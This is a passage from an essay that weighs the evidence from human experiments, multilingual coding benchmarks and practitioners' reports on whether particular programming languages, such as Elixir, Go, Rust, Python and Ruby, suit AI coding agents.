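The closest evidence comes from the second stages of Endoh's and Alderson's experiments, in which agents extended the programs they had just written. Neither stage shows an advantage for static languages, but the programs were small enough for an agent to reread all the code whenever it needed to.

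### Experiments on human programmers

*An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2013) tested whether types help people maintain code. Volunteers did nine small tasks in Java and the same nine in Groovy, a dynamic language that the study used as Java without the type declarations. Of the 36 volunteers who started, mostly students, 33 finished.

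The program was a video game of about 1,300 lines. Half the group began with Java and half with Groovy. The researchers renamed everything in one version so that the game looked like an email program, to stop people from repeating their first solution. The table gives the median times.

| Task | Java | Groovy |
|---|---|---|
| Use 2 unfamiliar classes | 480 s | 575 s |
| Use 4 unfamiliar classes | 567 s | 562 s |
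| Use 6 unfamiliar classes | 711 s | 1,010 s |
| Use 8 unfamiliar classes | 716 s | 880 s |
| Use 12 unfamiliar classes | 671 s | 1,046 s |
| Fix a type error: wrong kind of value | 197 s | 813 s |
| Fix a type error: two inputs in the wrong order | 116 s | 750 s |
| Fix a logic error: wrong action | 1,015 s | 639 s |
| Fix a logic error: missing step | 293 s | 282 s |

The researchers concluded that Java helped on six of the nine tasks, including both type errors. They found no reliable difference for the logic errors or for the task with four classes (a class is a unit of code that defines a kind of object, such as a player or an email). On those three tasks, people were faster in whichever language they used second, so practice mattered more than the language.

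Luu uses this experiment as an example of why such studies told him little. The researchers avoided loops and recursion because these would have made people's times vary more, so the tasks took only minutes. In his 2014 survey, *Literature review on the benefits of static types*, he noted that programmers differed from each other more than the languages did on every task except the two type errors. The code also had no comments or documentation, and the researchers had removed hints about types from the variable names, which made Groovy harder to work with than usual.

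Most of the studies in Luu's survey found small effects or none. One exception was a contest in which engineers had 90 minutes to design a small circuit. Five of the nine who used Verilog, which has no types, produced a working design, but none of the five who used the typed language VHDL finished in time. Luu doubted that this would apply to a normal project, where the extra early work VHDL requires might help later. He also disclosed his bias, which is that he likes types but hasn't noticed that they make him more productive.

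Agents make larger experiments possible. The 33 people spent a total of about 124 hours on the tasks, roughly as long as ten of Luu's ultra runs on Pandoc. Unlike a person, an agent can start the same task 40 times without remembering any other attempt. Luu thinks nobody would have paid professional programmers to write Zstandard decoders in so many languages.

Some longer experiments with people had results similar to his. Hanenberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 49 people spent an average of 27 hours writing two parts of a compiler. People wrote the smaller part, a scanner that splits code into words and symbols, faster in the dynamic language than in the static one. For the larger part, a parser that works out how those words and symbols fit together, the number of tests that people's programs passed did not differ significantly between the two languages. In another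 experiment, some of the extra code that static typing requires slowed people down on trivial tasks but made no significant difference on longer ones.

The Java and Groovy study also suggests that types might help an agent work in code someone else wrote. People who worked without types switched between files more often, probably because they had to search for information that a declaration would have given them. Each extra file an agent read would add to the cost of its session. Luu's tasks could not measure this because his agents only wrote new programs.

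## Claims made for Elixir, Go, Rust and other languages

A common claim among programmers is that Elixir, a dynamic language popular for web servers, suits AI unusually well. Most of the support comes from AutoCodeBench, a set of 3,920 problems in 20 languages, about 196 in each. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent tested more than 30 models on it. Of the Elixir problems, 97.5% were solved by at least one model, compared with 63.3% of the Python problems. But the two languages had different problems, and the Elixir ones were probably easier.

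### Elixir's lead in AutoCodeBench

To get hard problems without paying people to write them, *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with the solutions. A DeepSeek model turned real code from GitHub into self-contained programs and made up inputs for them. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct outputs, and the model then wrote a problem that each program would solve. In the main test, other models got one attempt at each problem and couldn't run their code, so the scores don't show how well a coding agent would do or what it would cost.

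The 97.5% figure counts a problem as solved if any model solved it. Individual models scored lower but also did best in Elixir. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4, which had the highest average. "Lite" is a smaller set of 1,586 problems that fewer models could solve.

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 on Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir | 97.5% | 80.3% | 65.6% |
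| Kotlin | 89.5% | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| C# | 88.4% | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| Python | 63.3% | 40.3% | 56.9% |
| Rust | 61.3% | 38.7% | 67.5% |
| TypeScript | 61.3% | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| PHP | 52.8% | 28.1% | 45.0% |
| All 20 languages | 74.8% | 52.4% | 64.5% |

To remove easy problems, Chou and colleagues had a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, try each one ten times. They dropped a problem if all ten attempts passed, which removed 25.1% of the Python problems. This filter works less well in a language the small model barely knows. Suppose it solves an easy problem in 99% of its attempts in Python but only 70% in Elixir, because it sometimes gets the syntax wrong. The chance that all ten attempts pass is:

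Python: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Elixir: 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 3%

The filter would usually remove the problem from the Python set and almost always leave it in the Elixir set, where a bigger model could solve it easily. Chou and colleagues noticed that the best models scored much higher in less common languages, and they think the small model probably failed to filter out the simple problems there.

The researchers used the method described above for six languages, including Python. For the other 14 they translated leftover problems, and those for Elixir were translated from Python. Translation alone can't explain Elixir's lead, because the Julia problems were also translated from Python and Claude Opus 4 solved only 55.5% of them.

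Results from very small models also suggest the Elixir set was easy. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 35.4% of the Elixir problems and 12.2% of the Python problems. A model that small is unlikely to have learned Elixir better than Python, so either the problems were easier or Elixir is a remarkably easy language to write. Endoh's two quick Elixir runs cost much more than his Ruby runs, which doesn't fit the second explanation.

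Faulty problems may have widened the gap. Six human annotators checked problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell and judged 87.6% of them valid. If the other 12.4% had tests that contradicted the description, the best possible score would be around 88%. Nobody checked the Elixir problems by hand, but Elixir's score of 97.5% is well above 88%, so its problems must have had fewer faults of this kind.

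On Lite, Opus 4's Elixir score was one point above its average, down from 28 points, and Elixir ranked ninth. Lite includes only 61 of the 198 Elixir problems. At most five of the original problems had gone unsolved by every model, so most of the missing ones were probably too easy. The smaller lead doesn't prove that Elixir has no advantage, because the researchers chose the Lite problems by how few models had solved them, which brings the languages' scores closer together whatever caused the original gap.

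### José Valim's explanation

José Valim, who created Elixir, took the Tencent result as a starting point in Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, a 2026 post on his company's blog. His main argument concerns immutability, which means that a function can't change the data it receives. Here is an example in Python:

```python
prices = [30, 10, 20]
report(prices)
print(prices[0])
```

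This code prints 30 unless `report` sorts or edits the list, so an agent has to read `report` to be sure. In Elixir, the same three steps always print 30, so an agent could open fewer files and save tokens.

Valim also points to documentation and stability. Elixir's documentation often includes examples that the test suite can run, so the examples in a model's training data are likely to work. The language has stayed on version 1 since 2014, and old tutorials still apply. These are sensible reasons to expect good results, but the choice of problems may have produced Elixir's lead.

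Valim adds that Elixir helps agents because it compiles in parallel, gives detailed warnings and often needs no separate services for caching or background jobs. He says he has no data for this part of his argument. The little evidence available looks unfavorable, since Elixir's Phoenix used the most tokens in Alderson's comparison of web frameworks.

### The same problems in 12 languages

A fairer comparison gives models identical problems in every language. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, did this with LiveCodeBench, the collection of contest problems that Wu and colleagues also used. Some of its problems ask for a Python function, which is hard to test in other languages. The researchers turned these into problems in which the program reads plain text and prints an answer. A table of numbers changes like this:

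```
Python input:     [[1,2,3],[4,5,6]]

plain text:       2
                  1 2 3
                  4 5 6
```

The first line of the text gives the number of rows. Any language can read this format, so the same tests work for all 12 languages. The researchers ran 24 downloadable models ten times each on problems from February to May 2025, which most of the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the models solved at the first attempt.

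| Model | Python | C++ | Go | Rust | Ruby | PHP | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 71.1 | 72.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 49.4 | 69.0 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 62.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 18.3 | 15.8 | 6.0 |

Python had the highest average score across all the models, at 48.2%, followed by Java and C++ at about 44%. But much of that lead came from models like Nemotron, which had little explicit training in other languages. GPT-OSS-120B, the best model overall, scored between 69.9% and 72.3% in nine of the 12 languages, including static languages such as Rust, Go and Java and dynamic ones such as Python and Ruby.

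C# and Scala were GPT-OSS-120B's weakest languages, possibly because of old compilers. The list of compilers includes a 2016 version of Scala and, for C#, the older Mono platform, although the main text mentions Microsoft's .NET 8. Modern code could fail to compile on that version of Scala or on Mono. But DeepSeek did about as well in Scala as in most other languages, so old compilers can't be the whole explanation.

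Ivanova and colleagues also found that wrong answers were the largest group of failures in almost every language, but C++, Java, Rust and Go had many more compile errors than Python. The models had no chance to correct these errors. For example, a Go program that imports a package without using it won't compile. An agent would see the error and delete the import, but in this benchmark the whole problem counts as failed. Multi-LCB therefore probably makes static languages look worse than they would in Codex or Claude Code.

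Multi-LCB doesn't include Elixir, so it can't settle Valim's claim. It does show that a model with broad training can perform almost equally well across languages, at least on contest problems.

Benchmarks that use real projects can't easily give every language the same tasks. In SWE-bench Multilingual, from early 2025, Kabir Khandpur had an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to fix 300 reported issues in open-source projects. It fixed 58% of the Rust issues and 29% of those in C and C++. But results also varied among Rust projects. The agent fixed all five issues in the command shell nushell and only two of seven in the code checker ruff, a larger gap than the one between Rust and C/C++. Khandpur says harder tasks in some languages may explain the results.

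### Ronacher on Go and new languages

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, made an influential case for Go in June 2025. His post *Agentic Coding Recommendations* strongly recommended Go for new server software. He wrote that he had compared languages on his own work, but he gave no figures, and he expected the post to age badly.

Some of his reasons concern the code itself. Go is a small language with few clever features, and functions receive what they need openly instead of through hidden machinery. By contrast, pytest, a popular Python testing tool, fills in a test's inputs by matching their names to functions that may be in another file:

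```python
def test_login(client):
    assert client.get("/login").status_code == 200
```

Nothing in this test shows where `client` comes from. Ronacher found that agents often got such code wrong and had trouble repairing it.

His other reasons concern tools. Go reruns only the tests a change could affect and reuses earlier results for the rest, so an agent can run one command and get results quickly. In Rust, agents sometimes failed because they misunderstood how to call `cargo test`, and Luu saw similar Cargo mistakes a year later. Python programs often started slowly, and agents start them repeatedly.

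By February 2026, Ronacher was arguing in *A Language For Agents* for languages designed with agents in mind. He accepted that models do much better in languages that are common in their training data, but thought that tools and stability matter too. In his experience, agents struggled with Swift, despite ample training data, because Apple's build tools are painful to use. They managed passably in Zig, which is less common in the training data and changes quickly, if he gave them the right documentation.

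He also argued against one of the features that make Haskell and F# compact. With type inference, a programmer can write this in Rust:

```rust
let total = order.total();
```

The compiler infers the type of `total`, and an editor can show it. An agent that opens only this file doesn't see the type, and has to find the definition of the function or wait for a compiler error. Writing `let total: Money` adds a few tokens and makes the type visible in the file. For the same reason, Ronacher likes that Go code puts the package name in front of each imported function, since an agent can find the function with a text search. He dislikes macros, which generate code that isn't visible in the file.

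In August 2026, the month of Luu's essay, Ronacher (2026) wrote in *Fast and Hard Code* that AI had made language choice "much less consequential". Agents can rewrite a program in another language, and programmers can use languages they have never learned. He had noticed people shipping Rust who would previously have avoided it. Others were choosing Zig, and he cited a Cloudflare service whose Git engine is written entirely in Zig.

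His earlier complaints may still be right. An agent may still waste time on Python's hidden connections, but that matters less if it eventually succeeds. If almost any language works, people can choose one for the speed of the finished program, which none of the token counts measure.

### Code that people don't read

Much of the argument for Python or Go assumes that someone will read the code. In *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026), a post on the ploeh blog, the programmer Mark Seemann asks which language to choose if nobody will read it. He disagrees with people who say models might as well write machine code, because machine code works on only one kind of processor. C would solve that problem, but it makes memory errors easy to introduce, and Luu found them in all of his C versions of Pandoc.

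Seemann would choose a language that lets a computer check as much as possible. His example is Idris, whose type system is even more expressive than Haskell's. In Idris, a type can include a list's length, so the compiler can reject a program that might take the first item of an empty list. He picked Idris partly because few people can read it, so that his readers would think about its other qualities. He expects JavaScript or Python to win in practice.

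He trusts types more than linters (tools that warn about suspicious code) because linters raise false alarms that a person has to judge. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) partly supports this. Three models received warnings from security checkers and often followed them even when the task required the flagged code, which broke the program. On one benchmark, the checkers flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs.

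Seemann admits that no type system can catch a misunderstanding of what the customer wants, which is the kind of mistake an agent could make in the Guards of Atlantis 2 task.

Valim (2026), in *Evolving programming languages in the AI era*, reached a similar position in September. He now ranks token efficiency near the bottom of his goals for a language, since models are getting cheaper and context windows larger. He has had agents write Elixir, Rust, JavaScript and the proof language Lean, and found that differences in syntax seemed to affect them much less than him. Like Ronacher, he wants types written out, because agents can do the tedious work of writing them and a language that never has to infer a type can offer stronger checks.

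Valim would also give agents tools for work that people find too tedious or difficult, such as proofs and model checking, in addition to the tools people already use. In model checking, a program explores the possible states of a simplified design, and the results help test the real system. Luu's Lean 4 agents wrote mostly irrelevant proofs, which suggests some caution.

### Ruby, Python and TypeScript in one company

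Most of these arguments include no measurements. Michael Carroll, who runs a company that maintains the same software package in Ruby, Python and TypeScript, took some for *AI’s favorite coding language is also the most expensive*, a post in the newsletter Everything Engineer. He had Claude Code add the same feature to all three versions, using 19 sessions. Carroll had already argued publicly that Ruby suits agents best.

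His first comparison wasn't fair, because only the Python project included an instruction for the agent to run every check before finishing. When he added the instruction to the other two, the order changed, with Ruby generally the fastest and cheapest, TypeScript close behind, and Python much worse.

The logs showed that this was because the agent kept searching for the right copy of Python, trying one location after another and reinstalling packages. A Python session used about 25 shell commands, compared with 17 for Ruby and 15 for TypeScript. Carroll then changed the project's setup, and the cost fell.

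| Python setup | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes (median of four sessions) | 14 min 18 s | 4.9 million |
| Fixed Python version and one command for all checks (first session) | 9 min 31 s | 3.78 million |
| Agent told to use only the approved commands (first session) | 6 min 3 s | 2.76 million |

The last session was faster than the median Ruby session and used 44% fewer tokens than Python sessions had used before. A second session with the same setup used about a million tokens more. Carroll warns that one session can take twice as long as another identical one, so chance may explain much of the improvement. The repeated searches in the logs are better evidence than the averages, because they show the agent doing work unrelated to the feature or to Python's types.

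Endoh's agents didn't have this trouble because each Python program was a single new file. Python can therefore be one of the cheapest languages in one experiment and the most expensive in another.

### Evidence for the proposed causes

People usually say a language should suit agents because models know it well, its compiler catches mistakes, its code is explicit, everyone writes it in the same style, or it has good libraries.

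The claim with the best evidence is that agents do better in familiar languages. Nemotron solved 64.4% of the contest problems in Python and 2.8% of the same problems in Rust, a gap far too large for code length or typing to explain. But an agent can partly make up for unfamiliarity. In January 2026, Willison asked for a program in a brand-new language, and the first attempt didn't compile. Claude Code then searched the language's example programs, read the compiler's messages and produced a working version. The extra searching uses tokens, so an unfamiliar language may still be more expensive even when the agent succeeds.

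There is also good evidence that feedback helps, but less evidence that it has to come from a type checker. When Chou and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V3 the errors from running its code, its average score across all 20 languages rose from 48.1% to 59.7% after three rounds, with most of the gain in the first. The languages included both statically and dynamically typed ones, and a crash in a dynamically typed language such as Python also gives the model feedback.

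*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of types. It describes a company that switched from Claude Opus to a weaker model run on its own computers. After the switch, the paper's measure of later repairs rose from 48.4% to 86.8% in Python and from 41.7% to 63.3% in TypeScript. The TypeScript compiler may have caught some of the weaker model's mistakes before they became separate repairs, but the differences between the two languages weren't statistically significant either before or after the switch. Changing the model had a far larger effect than the language.

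The evidence for explicit code comes mainly from the reports of experienced programmers. Ronacher and Valim independently came to prefer written-out types, which is some evidence, but neither measured the effect. Endoh's type-checked versions of Python and Ruby cost more than the plain ones, but the benefit of types should appear when an agent changes code it hasn't seen. A direct test would have agents add the same features to two copies of a large TypeScript project, one unchanged and one with every type written out.

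In Multi-LCB, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well in JavaScript as in Go (70.5% and 69.9%), and both Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek did about ten points better in JavaScript. If a uniform style helps, Go ought to have an advantage, because its standard formatter makes most programs look alike. But contest programs are a poor test of this idea, because they rarely use the outside packages whose constant changes Ronacher complained about.

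The importance of libraries is the hardest to judge, since Endoh and Luu both chose tasks that agents had to complete without them. Ronacher thinks they matter less than they used to. When he needed an Ethernet driver in JavaScript, he had an agent rewrite one that existed in other languages. Valim expects small languages to catch up in the same way, but he worries that people will stop building shared libraries if an agent can make a private one on request. A rewritten library needs testing and maintenance, and neither of them says how much work that takes.

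### Luu's judgment on particular languages

Luu thinks most claims that a particular language is good for AI seem to be wrong, and gives claims about Ruby, Clojure, J and Elixir as examples. He adds that it isn't clear what is right. The results of his two tasks also didn't support the common beliefs that Haskell is strong and PHP is weak.

The benchmarks support his view of PHP only if they use the same problems for every language. PHP came last of the 20 languages in AutoCodeBench, where Elixir came first, so anyone who accepts Elixir's ranking should also accept PHP's. In Multi-LCB, Qwen3-235B scored higher in PHP than in Rust, Ruby or Go, and GPT-OSS-120B's PHP score was only five points below its Python score.

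Luu's doubts about Ruby don't contradict Endoh or Carroll, who both found it cheap on small tasks. He rejects the broader claim that Ruby is particularly well suited to AI, which would have to hold for larger tasks too.

Clojure did poorly on Zstandard but much better on Pandoc, so a single task is weak evidence of how well a language suits coding agents. The case for J is weaker, since its short programs brought no visible benefit.

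Luu's tasks leave out much of what Valim praises about Elixir. A Zstandard decoder and a document converter each read data, transform it and stop. Neither has to serve thousands of users at once, run jobs in the background or keep working after part of it crashes. Elixir could still be a good choice for an agent building a system with those requirements, but nobody has yet published a comparison in which agents build the same system of this kind in several languages.
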